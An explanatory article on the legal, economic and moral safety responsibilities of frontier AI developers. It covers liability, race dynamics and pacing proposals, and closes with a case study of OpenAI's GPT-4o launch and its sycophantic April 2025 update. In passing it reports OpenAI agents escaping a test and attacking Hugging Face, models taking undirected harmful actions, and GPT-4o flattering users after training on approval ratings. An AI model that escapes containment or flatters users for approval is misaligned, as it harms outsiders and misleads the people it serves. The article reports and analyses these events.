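# The safety responsibilities of companies that build and sell language models

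## Who sells language models, and four meanings of responsibility

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable models, which the industry calls "frontier models", and sell or give away access to them. These companies' safety responsibilities are what they owe, by law or otherwise, to people who use the models, businesses that build on them, and people who never chose to deal with them.

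*AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, reports that the UK government defines safety as the "prevention and mitigation of harms" from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. This broad definition covers both a diagnostic tool that works less well for ethnic minorities and a model that helps someone make a weapon. The briefing also reports continuing disagreement about what the risks are and how likely they are.

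### What the companies sell

A developer (the company that trains the model; EU law calls it the "provider") makes a model by running a very large amount of text through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and changing them until the program predicts the next fragment of text well. Further training on worked examples and on ratings of the model's replies enables it to answer questions and refuse some requests. The program generates each reply one fragment at a time, and nobody writes the replies in advance. At each step it calculates how probable each possible next fragment is and usually picks among the likely ones partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers.

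Most people know language models through chat services such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, which are free for limited use and offer subscriptions for heavier use. OpenAI also introduced advertising on ChatGPT in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

Other companies buy access for their own software. Their programs send text to the developer's computers through an application programming interface (API) and get text back. The developer charges by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Anthropic calls charging by use "pay-for-intelligence", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Grandhi (2026) attributes 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 to usage-based billing in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*, an analysis for the data firm GlobalData.

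An agent is a model with access to tools. The surrounding software carries out the actions the model proposes, such as running a command, opening a page or sending an e-mail. It then returns the result to the model and repeats the process until the task ends or somebody stops it. Programming agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, are the best-selling kind. An agent's mistake can delete files directly, whereas a wrong answer in a chat window has no effect until a person acts on it.

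Some developers publish a model's weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have both released such open-weight models. When a model runs on the developer's own machines, the developer can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or swap in a corrected version. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot recall them, and anyone with some skill can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

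### From developer to bystander

A deployer is a business or public body that uses a developer's model in its own product or service. The user is the person who types the question. A bystander is anyone affected by the result who had no part in the exchange. The machine-learning company Hugging Face became a bystander in the summer of 2026 when, as Rough recounts, OpenAI agents escaped an internal test and hacked into the company.

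Real supply chains are longer than this. Grandhi notes that 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A shop might rent its bot from a software vendor, which buys model access from a cloud company, which resells the developer's model, so four firms are involved in one reply about a late parcel. One firm can also have several roles. OpenAI both develops the model inside ChatGPT and deploys it. Grandhi counts Amazon as Anthropic's investor, lender, cloud supplier, marketplace, customer and competitor.

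Harm can start at any of these links. Rough traces risks from the choice of training data through to misuse by users, and reports the view that safety depends on where a system is used as well as on the model's capabilities. A model that drafts marketing copy well may be a bad choice for a poisons helpline. So each firm in the chain can blame another for the harm, sometimes correctly.

### How big the business is

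OpenAI told investors in November 2026 that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by PYMNTS. That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, the great majority of whom pay nothing.

OpenAI's revenue is harder to establish. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report, cites one unnamed person for the third-quarter figure of $10 billion, and OpenAI declined to comment, so the figure is best treated as unaudited. Annualised revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). An earlier figure for the same measure was near $70 billion. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T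 as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes the drop partly to a different accounting treatment. This is weak evidence from a small trade site, but a change in accounting would help explain the apparent $20 billion drop.

Anthropic's figures are more reliable because it has sold shares to the public and had to publish accounts first. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the offering had closed, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each, or about $94 billion of stock. Existing shareholders sold a small part of this. The company's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). US securities rules require audited annual accounts in such a filing, so those three figures should have been audited.

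Anthropic reported revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and $33.24 billion for the first nine months, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) describes the quarter's results as unaudited. Annualised revenue reached $81 billion at the end of October, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026).

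On these figures, Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI in the same quarter, $17 billion to $10 billion, although Bloomberg cautions that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, and OpenAI had a reported operating loss of $10.9 billion.

More than 11,900 Anthropic customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September, and the five largest accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. According to Blake, businesses also provide more than half of OpenAI's revenue. Some of what these businesses buy goes into products for people who have no account with either developer and may not know that a language model is involved.

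### Four meanings of "responsible"

People call these companies responsible in at least four senses, and arguments go wrong when someone answers a question about one sense with facts about another. A legal duty requires a company to test, warn, report and take care before any harm occurs. Liability requires it to pay for harm that has already occurred. A public promise is something the company has announced it will do. A moral obligation is something it ought to do even if no law or promise requires it.

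In an invented case, a shop that sells cleaning products runs a customer-service bot on a developer's model. A customer asks how to remove limescale from a toilet, and the bot suggests pouring acidic descaler on top of the bleach already in the bowl. The mixture gives off chlorine gas. The customer ends up in hospital, and so does her son, who was in the next room and had never heard of the bot.

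The shop owed its customers a duty of care long before that afternoon. This is a legal duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to others, and a court could well think those steps included testing the bot with questions about mixing products. Statutes can add duties for the developer, such as testing a model or reporting serious failures, and an authority can enforce them even if no customer is harmed. The EU and some American states have passed such laws. In 2024 Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. Rough found no such legislation by October 2026, only new powers to make regulations on AI safety, which the government had not used.

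If the customer wants compensation, she can sue the shop and perhaps the developer, and the two companies may then have a separate dispute over which of them must pay under their contract. Liability does not always match preventive duties. A developer can break a testing rule and owe no damages because nobody was harmed, and under some rules it can owe damages even if it took every reasonable precaution.

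Suppose the developer had announced that it checks every new version for dangerous household advice, but had skipped the check this time. This announcement is a voluntary commitment, which the company can change on its own. The customer was not a party to it and usually could not sue the developer just for breaking it. But a regulator may treat a false public claim as deceptive, and her lawyers would cite the announcement as proof that the developer knew of the danger.

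Even if the developer kept every promise and obeyed every statute, we can still ask whether it acted morally. Suppose its staff had seen the same advice about bleach in another shop's logs a month earlier, and no rule required them to tell anyone. Most people would think they should have told the other shops. The developer could reply that it has thousands of customers and cannot vet what each one does, and that a seller of bleach ought to know about bleach. But it was also earning money on each of those exchanges, and only it could have noticed the pattern.

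Some obligations fit more than one of these senses. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic tells investors that as a public benefit corporation it must balance their financial interests against both the interests of people materially affected by its conduct and its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. This is close to a moral obligation in legal form. It would not help the family in hospital much, because the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, leaves enforcement to stockholders.

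### The legal vocabulary

Details vary between countries and between American states, but the same few terms recur.

Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. The customer would have to show that the shop or the developer owed her a duty of care, fell short of what a sensible company would have done, and injured her as a result. Foreseeability limits this liability to the kinds of harm that a reasonable company would have anticipated. A seller of cleaning products should clearly anticipate that mixing bleach and acid could expose someone to chlorine, but this is less obvious for a company whose model is also used for many unrelated tasks. To prove causation, the customer must normally show that she would not have been injured without the fault, and that the link between the fault and the injury is not too remote. Her claim would be weak if she was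 already pouring when she asked, because she might have been injured anyway.

Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the harm the product causes, however carefully the maker worked. A design defect is a flaw in the product's plan, so it is present in every copy, unlike a manufacturing flaw in a single unit. Many American courts look for a reasonable alternative design that would have avoided the injury. Failure to warn means that the maker did not tell people about a danger they had no good reason to notice themselves. In both kinds of case, courts often consider what was reasonable, so strict liability can be less strict than its name suggests. Whether a chatbot counts as a product is also disputed.

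### Why general-purpose models strain these terms

Much of this vocabulary was developed for goods like lawnmowers and medicines, where the maker determines what the product does before it leaves the factory. But the developer of a language model does not write each output. In the first of the 88 risk factors in its prospectus, Anthropic warns that its models have misbehaved, "including by taking harmful actions that no user or third party directed" (quoted in Mint, *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, 2026).

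The two sides can disagree about what counts as the "design" of the advice about bleach. A developer can argue that no engineer chose those words and that nobody knows how to remove every bad reply. The claimant can answer that the developer chose the training data, the ratings, the filters and the release date, and that a filter for questions about mixing chemicals is an alternative design like any other. *Rough* notes that commercial systems tend to come with filters, and that these are not infallible. Both arguments have some merit. The outcome probably depends a good deal on how specific a fix the claimant can name, and on what else that fix would have blocked.

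Open-ended uses also make harms harder to foresee and to warn about. The maker of a lawnmower can more or less list what people do with it. A developer sells the same model to a bank, a school and a shop that sells bleach, and has only patchy knowledge of how they use it. Grandhi reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who were violating its policies generated 5–7% of its revenue between January and September 2026; Anthropic cut them off in August. It is close to certain that some customer will get dangerous advice, but hard to predict this particular advice in this shop, and "foreseeable" could refer to the general risk or to the specific case. A notice that the model can make mistakes applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't warn the customer about descaler in particular. The developer gives more detailed warnings to the shop, but customers using the bot don't see them.

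Companies also keep updating their models. According to Grandhi, models released in the previous six months generated more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the September quarter. A shop that tested its bot in spring could easily be running it on a different model by autumn, and its tests would then cover a product that customers no longer use. After an accident, the version that gave the advice may no longer be available. Even if it is, it may answer the same question differently because its output is partly random, so saved logs become the best evidence of what happened.

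Updates also help claimants, because a developer has less excuse for leaving a fault in place when it is easy to repair. A carmaker with a faulty brake has to persuade owners to bring their cars in, but a developer that hosts its own model can often change it for every shop overnight. If the developer has published the model's weights, it can't update the copy on a shop's own server, which can keep recommending descaler and bleach until somebody at the shop replaces it.

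## Why a company may spend too little on safety, and what pushes the other way

In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. For example, a factory may save money by emptying its waste into a river while fishermen downstream lose income. People harmed by a language model are often in a similar position, because they bought nothing from the developer and may find it hard to get compensation.

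### The arithmetic of a safeguard

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is about to release a model with a 2% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. A $50 million safeguard would cut the chance to 1%. The expected harm, meaning the cost of the disaster multiplied by its probability, would fall from $200 million to $100 million. The safeguard is well worth buying for society, since it removes $100 million of expected harm for $50 million.

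Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and would prevent $100 million of harm. If the developer expects lawsuits, fines and lost customers to cost it only 20% of that harm, the safeguard saves it $20 million, and a company that looks only at profit will skip it. Such a company would have to expect to pay for at least half of the harm before it would pay for the safeguard.

The developer can agree with its critics about every probability and still reach this answer. The result depends on the 20%, and nobody knows that figure for a real developer. It is almost certainly below 100%, because some victims never find out that a model was involved, and others cannot prove causation or lose too little to justify a lawsuit. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish injurers who escape liability from injurers who are liable but cannot pay. If a company escapes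 liability for four harms in five, a court can in principle restore its incentive to prevent harm by awarding five times the damage in the fifth case, but a larger award adds no incentive if the company cannot pay it.

Delaying a release can cost a developer more than the safeguard that causes the delay. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from its newest models, so an extra month of testing may cost it far more than the testers' salaries. But delay can also hurt people outside the company. If a model speeds up a cure, patients gain much more than the developer charges. A profit-seeking company may therefore undervalue an early release for the same reason it undervalues safety, which is that much of the benefit goes to others.

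### Harms larger than the company

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) calls a party "judgment proof" if it cannot pay in full what it legally owes, and applies the term to firms as well as individuals. Suppose a disaster costs $1,000 billion and the developer is worth $100 billion. Even if every victim sues and wins, the developer pays at most a tenth of the cost. A safeguard that cuts the chance of this disaster from 0.2% to 0.1% saves society $1 billion in expectation but saves the developer at most $100 million. Because the developer can lose no more than $100 billion, it has no financial reason to spend more on preventing a larger disaster than on preventing a $100 billion one.

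The hypothetical $100 billion is close to the value of the stock Anthropic sold in November. The whole company is worth far more on paper, and it was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). But most of a young company's market value reflects expected future profit, and a disaster on this scale would probably wipe out that value before any victim collected damages. Shareholders would lose their shares but none of their other assets.

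As MacMinn (2002) points out in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, strict liability and negligence also give a company different incentives when its assets are limited. In the example of the $10 billion disaster and the $50 million safeguard, a developer under strict liability pays for the disaster whether or not it installed the safeguard, so the safeguard cuts its chance of losing everything from 2% to 1%. That is worth $50 million only to a company with at least $5 billion to lose. Under negligence, a developer that installs the safeguard has taken reasonable care and owes nothing. Its risk falls from 2% to zero, so the safeguard is worth buying for a company with at least $2.5 billion. This advantage of negligence disappears if courts do not know which safeguards to expect, which is a real possibility with a technology this new.

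### The race model

Competition can lead a company to spend too little on safety even if it would bear all the harm from a disaster itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledges that companies competing for money can lower one another's standards and so make AI more dangerous.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this idea mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works without a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 minus "enmity" to each of the other teams, where enmity is how much a team minds losing.

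The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, so half of such races end in disaster.

The leader can't be more careful without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the runner-up could overtake by dropping its own to just under 0.6. That would give it a nearly 60% chance of a safe win, worth almost 0.6. Holding back would be worth only 0.48, because the leader would have an 80% chance of winning safely and the runner-up values a rival's safe win at 0.6. If the leader chose 0.5, overtaking and holding back would both be worth 0.3, so the runner-up would have no reason to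 overtake.

Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill. With more teams, the top two are likely to be closer together, so the leader has less room for caution. More surprisingly, information about capabilities also increases the danger, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can tell how little safety it has to give up to get ahead.

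Several of the model's assumptions fit today's industry badly. It has one winner, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both earn billions of dollars a quarter. It treats safety purely as a handicap, although customers will pay for some kinds of it. Each team chooses once, so nobody learns from a small accident, but real companies sometimes do. For example, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after internal tests, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). The model also leaves out courts, regulators and agreements between teams.

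Other simplifications make the model too optimistic. It assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but in reality a careless company in fourth place could also cause one. The assumption of a single winner may become more realistic if AI systems increasingly build their successors, because a small lead could then grow quickly. The 50% in the example is not a forecast, but a company with a narrow lead could plausibly lose it by being cautious. Amodei writes that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and for that reason calls a six-week delay "very substantial", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

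### Do companies already have enough reason to be careful?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a post on 15 September 2026 that every developer has both the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace. According to Mathur's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (2026), his reasons are that users will reject agents that do not follow their instructions and that companies face liability if their systems cause harm. He gave the example of Meta's own Muse model, which the company delayed "for several months to focus on safety and security" without asking its rivals to wait. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also expects market pressure to hold companies to account, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

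The Muse delay is evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, though Zuckerberg is the only source for why it happened. His point about users is right for harms that fall directly on the customer. A bank that buys a programming agent suffers when the agent deletes its records, so it will test the agent and pay more for a reliable one. OpenAI and Anthropic depend heavily on business customers, which gives these buyers bargaining power.

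But the same bank has little reason to pay for a safeguard that stops a stranger from getting help with a biological weapon. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers would want an agent that followed his instructions perfectly. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July, could not have protected itself by choosing a better-behaved agent. Liability is supposed to cover these cases, but the 20% and one-tenth figures weaken Zuckerberg's argument here. He is probably right about ordinary product failures but wrong about rare, very large harms to outsiders.

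Staff also put pressure on companies. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading developers had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media, and calls the whole process a "race to the top".

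This account comes from an interested party, and the blogger thezvi suggests in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that some candidates may name the practice just to fit in. His larger objection is that Anthropic has to stay near the front of the field to raise other companies' standards, which also encourages everyone to race towards more powerful systems. Resignations can put pressure on a company too. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September with a public warning about extinction. But resignations are less effective than recruitment, because the staff who worry least are the ones who stay.

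Reputation helps only to the extent that outsiders can tell careful companies from those that just say they are careful. Insurers have more reason than the public to find out which companies are careful. An insurer covering the full $10 billion disaster would need a premium of at least $200 million without the safeguard and $100 million with it. The $100 million discount would persuade the developer to spend $50 million on the safeguard. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve companies' incentives to be careful when insurers can observe how careful they are, and to weaken those incentives when insurers can't. His other remedy, a minimum level of assets, can keep poorer firms out of an activity.

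Insurance covers only what a company legally owes. If courts would make the developer pay for just 20% of the harm, the discount shrinks to $20 million and the safeguard again costs the developer more than it saves. Insurers can also refuse to cover the risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers, including AIG, had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. An exclusion might make a business more careful about which model it buys, but it leaves less money to compensate victims.

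Finally, a company may behave well to avoid stricter rules. How much it fears them depends on where it is. Fortune (2026) reported in August that David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, argued that an AI regulator would create queues of models waiting for approval and handicap the United States against China. California's governor, by contrast, ordered work in September on independent oversight and a "kill switch" for rogue models. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, the British prime minister wants countries to agree on safeguards, including incident reporting and independent assessment of developers. He wants them agreed at a summit in November 2027, which is a long way off for an industry that replaces its products every few months.

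### Slowing down together

If each developer would slow down provided its rivals did, an agreement could slow them all down even if none would do so alone. Amodei proposed something like this in September. His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of agents could go wrong. He feared that a more capable group with the same faults could take over much of the internet within 6–12 months.

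His plan had three steps. Each developer would give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would negotiate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae objected that this step lets outsiders watch the company but doesn't slow it down. In February, Anthropic had also dropped an earlier promise to pause.

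Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace development and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", which endorses no particular policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes. He later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would do little about accidents inside a developer, such as the escape that led to the Hugging Face attack.

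Antitrust law is an obstacle to the second step. It generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, because such agreements usually hurt buyers. Amodei wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps to enforce that law, said on 15 September, giving his personal view, that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. The regulation would keep new competitors out, and the exemption would let the existing companies stop competing with one another. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, made a similar complaint.

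Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said that the companies needed no waiver to talk about safety and had been talking about it for weeks. Several antitrust experts pointed out that US authorities already allow companies to share information about cybersecurity. Lehane and Amodei may both be right, because telling a rival about a dangerous fault is legally much safer than agreeing with that rival to delay training the next model.

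*AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust specialists by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found almost no support for an exemption written by Congress. Most of the quoted specialists thought existing law was adequate, and many wanted the authorities to publish guidance or answer companies' questions quickly. One raised a 1978 Supreme Court case about the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low prices led to unsafe work, and the court rejected that defence. An agreement to release models slowly because competition is dangerous looks uncomfortably similar. So Ferguson has good reason to distrust a broad exemption, but Amodei is right that companies face real legal risk under existing law if they agree to slow down together.

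A statute that binds every developer avoids the problem, since the companies do not have to agree on anything. In the race model, a minimum safety level for all teams would limit how far the runner-up could cut its own safety to overtake. Amodei's November essay puts the emphasis here. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the five principles he wants in legislation:

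- Developers would assess risks before training, internal use and release, and publish serious incidents.
- A government body or authorised third party would test and audit models, and the authorities could block dangerous ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company.
- Developers would wait 60–90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor.
- Safety and security requirements would rise with a model's capability.

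Acting alone, Anthropic also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and began a trial of a 14-day version of the waiting period, with safety research exempt. This partly answers Infobae's objection. But outsiders never saw the original schedule and cannot check the new one, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research, and it released new models on 9 November. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

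Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself at all, especially when led by the company that is winning. Legislation partly meets this objection, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the rules would stifle newcomers, who can less easily afford to comply. Amodei would apply his rules only to companies at or near the frontier. That would spare small firms, but a challenger would face the full burden just as it was catching up.

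International restraint is harder still, partly because compliance is hard to check. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that satellites could count the missiles limited by Cold War treaties, while a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The column also describes a newer race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its scenarios, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The scenario ends when the laggard comes to fear catastrophe more, but cutting off its chip supply does not end it. Reactions from Trump and China's state-run Global Times do not suggest that an agreement is near. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump replied to Amodei that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb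 Chinese AI.

### Charging for near misses

Amodei's November essay also opposes weakening existing liability, although he thinks liability alone cannot ensure safety. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, wants much stronger liability. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he starts from the judgment-proof problem, which is that some harms are so large that no court could collect the damages. No insurer could cover them either, so he calls the risk of such harms uninsurable. He proposes charging developers for this risk earlier, when the same kind of failure causes a smaller accident. The court would add punitive damages to the victim's compensation to reflect the catastrophe that the developer risked.

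Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a weakness gives a developer worth $100 billion a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing a $1,000 billion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can pay at most $100 billion, so its expected payment is only $100 million, leaving $900 million uncovered. Suppose the same weakness also has a 10% chance of causing a $10 million accident first. If the court would add $9 billion in punitive damages for that accident, the expected punitive damages are $900 million, which gives the developer a reason to fix the weakness now.

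The attack on Hugging Face resembles the accidents Weil has in mind. Amodei describes the economic damage as minimal but thinks more capable agents with similar faults could cause hundreds of billions of dollars' worth. Under Weil's rule, a court that held OpenAI liable could ask how much of that larger risk the company had knowingly taken.

A court would struggle to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, because experts disagree enormously about it, and if the estimate is ten times too high, so is the award. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop. The Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution, and the $9 billion award in the example is 900 times the $10 million compensation. Weil's rule also does nothing about a catastrophe that happens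 without a smaller accident first. And a developer that could owe that much has a powerful reason to hide an accident, so the rule would work only if somebody outside the company could find out about it.

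## GPT-4o: how OpenAI decided to launch, update and retire one model

Outsiders can rarely see how a developer weighs safety against sales. GPT-4o is an exception, because OpenAI published two accounts of its worst mistake with the model and dozens of current and former employees talked to reporters. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and by spring 2025 it was ChatGPT's default model.

### The launch, May 2024

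OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) reported, citing anonymous sources, that OpenAI chose the date to take attention away from Google. OpenAI replied that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

The launch was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI had promised not to release any model that scored "high" or "critical" on any of the risks it tracked, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or persuasion.

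Testers had little time to work out the scores. One of Kahn and colleagues' sources said that testers had nine days and worked more than 20 hours on some of those days. Safety staff asked Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, for more time. She had delayed earlier launches for them, but this time she said the date could not move. The Washington Post reported in July 2024, in an article republished by the Sun Journal, that testing took one week. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

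A member of OpenAI's preparedness team told the Post that a week was enough to complete the tests, though he admitted that the timing was "squeezed". His team had rehearsed and had human evaluators waiting in several cities. In April it had also agreed with Murati that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. This plan was sensible because it let the company keep its launch date without ignoring a bad result. But it depended on the testers finding any problem in time, and Kahn and colleagues reported that OpenAI had not entirely finished or verified the tests by launch day.

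The test results favoured a launch. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o system card*, the model scored low in three of the four risk categories and borderline medium in persuasion. One of Kahn and colleagues' sources said that a researcher later found signs of a "high" persuasion risk, which should have blocked the release. OpenAI said that the later tests were flawed and that hundreds of millions of people had since used the model safely. Outsiders can't check whether the tests were flawed, and the record of safe use is weak evidence because a company would seldom hear about it if its model talked somebody into a false belief.

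So nobody has shown that OpenAI knew the model was dangerous and launched it anyway. The better-supported complaint is that a commercial deadline limited how much evidence the testers could collect. More time might not have revealed the harm GPT-4o later became notorious for, because OpenAI did not study users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT until that autumn.

OpenAI promised to allow more time in future. But Kahn and colleagues heard similar complaints about its next major model, o1, which it released in September 2024. Some staff thought o1 was not safe enough, and a source said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, wanted to release it quickly to impress investors. Two members of the board's safety committee defended the release and described the evaluations as rigorous.

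In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers of GPT-4 had six months and that a current tester called the change "reckless". OpenAI replied that it used automated tools and tested near-final versions of its models. Automation can make a shorter test just as thorough, at least for dangers someone has already thought of. The evidence of haste is therefore stronger for GPT-4o, where a member of OpenAI's team confirmed much of the story, than for the later models.

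A former employee told the newsletter Obsolete that even inside the company, "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it".

### The update that flattered users, April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic. It praised bad ideas and encouraged people's anger, doubts and impulsive plans. The following week, OpenAI admitted in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller explanation on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

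When OpenAI updates a model, it has the model write replies to a request, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that users ask about a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 0.9 for quality and gets a thumbs-up from 40% of users, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 for quality and gets a thumbs-up from 80%. If user ratings make up a fifth of the total score and quality makes up the rest, the honest reply scores higher, 0.80 to 0.64. If ratings make up half, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65, and training unintentionally pushes the model towards flattery.

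OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the new signal, had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. The company had relied on users' preferences before. In *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, ziyunli quotes a Wall Street Journal article on how OpenAI trained GPT-4o on comparisons in which users picked the better of two replies. According to the Journal, early versions that relied heavily on such signals barely improved at science or reasoning, but engineers kept using the signals because people liked the model, even though some staff had warned that overusing them could make it unsafe.

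Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the tests for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. The small group seemed to like the new version, but some of the expert testers who chatted with it said it felt slightly off.

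OpenAI chose the numbers over the testers' impressions and later described this as "the wrong call". The A/B test was a poor check on this update. OpenAI had trained the model to win users' approval, so a test that measured their approval was likely to go well.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a less flattering account of the decision. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times. Four said that users of the new version, which staff called HH, were more likely to come back every day. Return rates had become an important measure of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone complained that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel about sycophancy.

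OpenAI says its hands-on testers never explicitly flagged sycophancy, so the two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. In both, users' reactions outweighed the testers' doubts.

Users soon mocked the update. When one asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives with every chat, and on Monday it began rolling back the update, which took about 24 hours.

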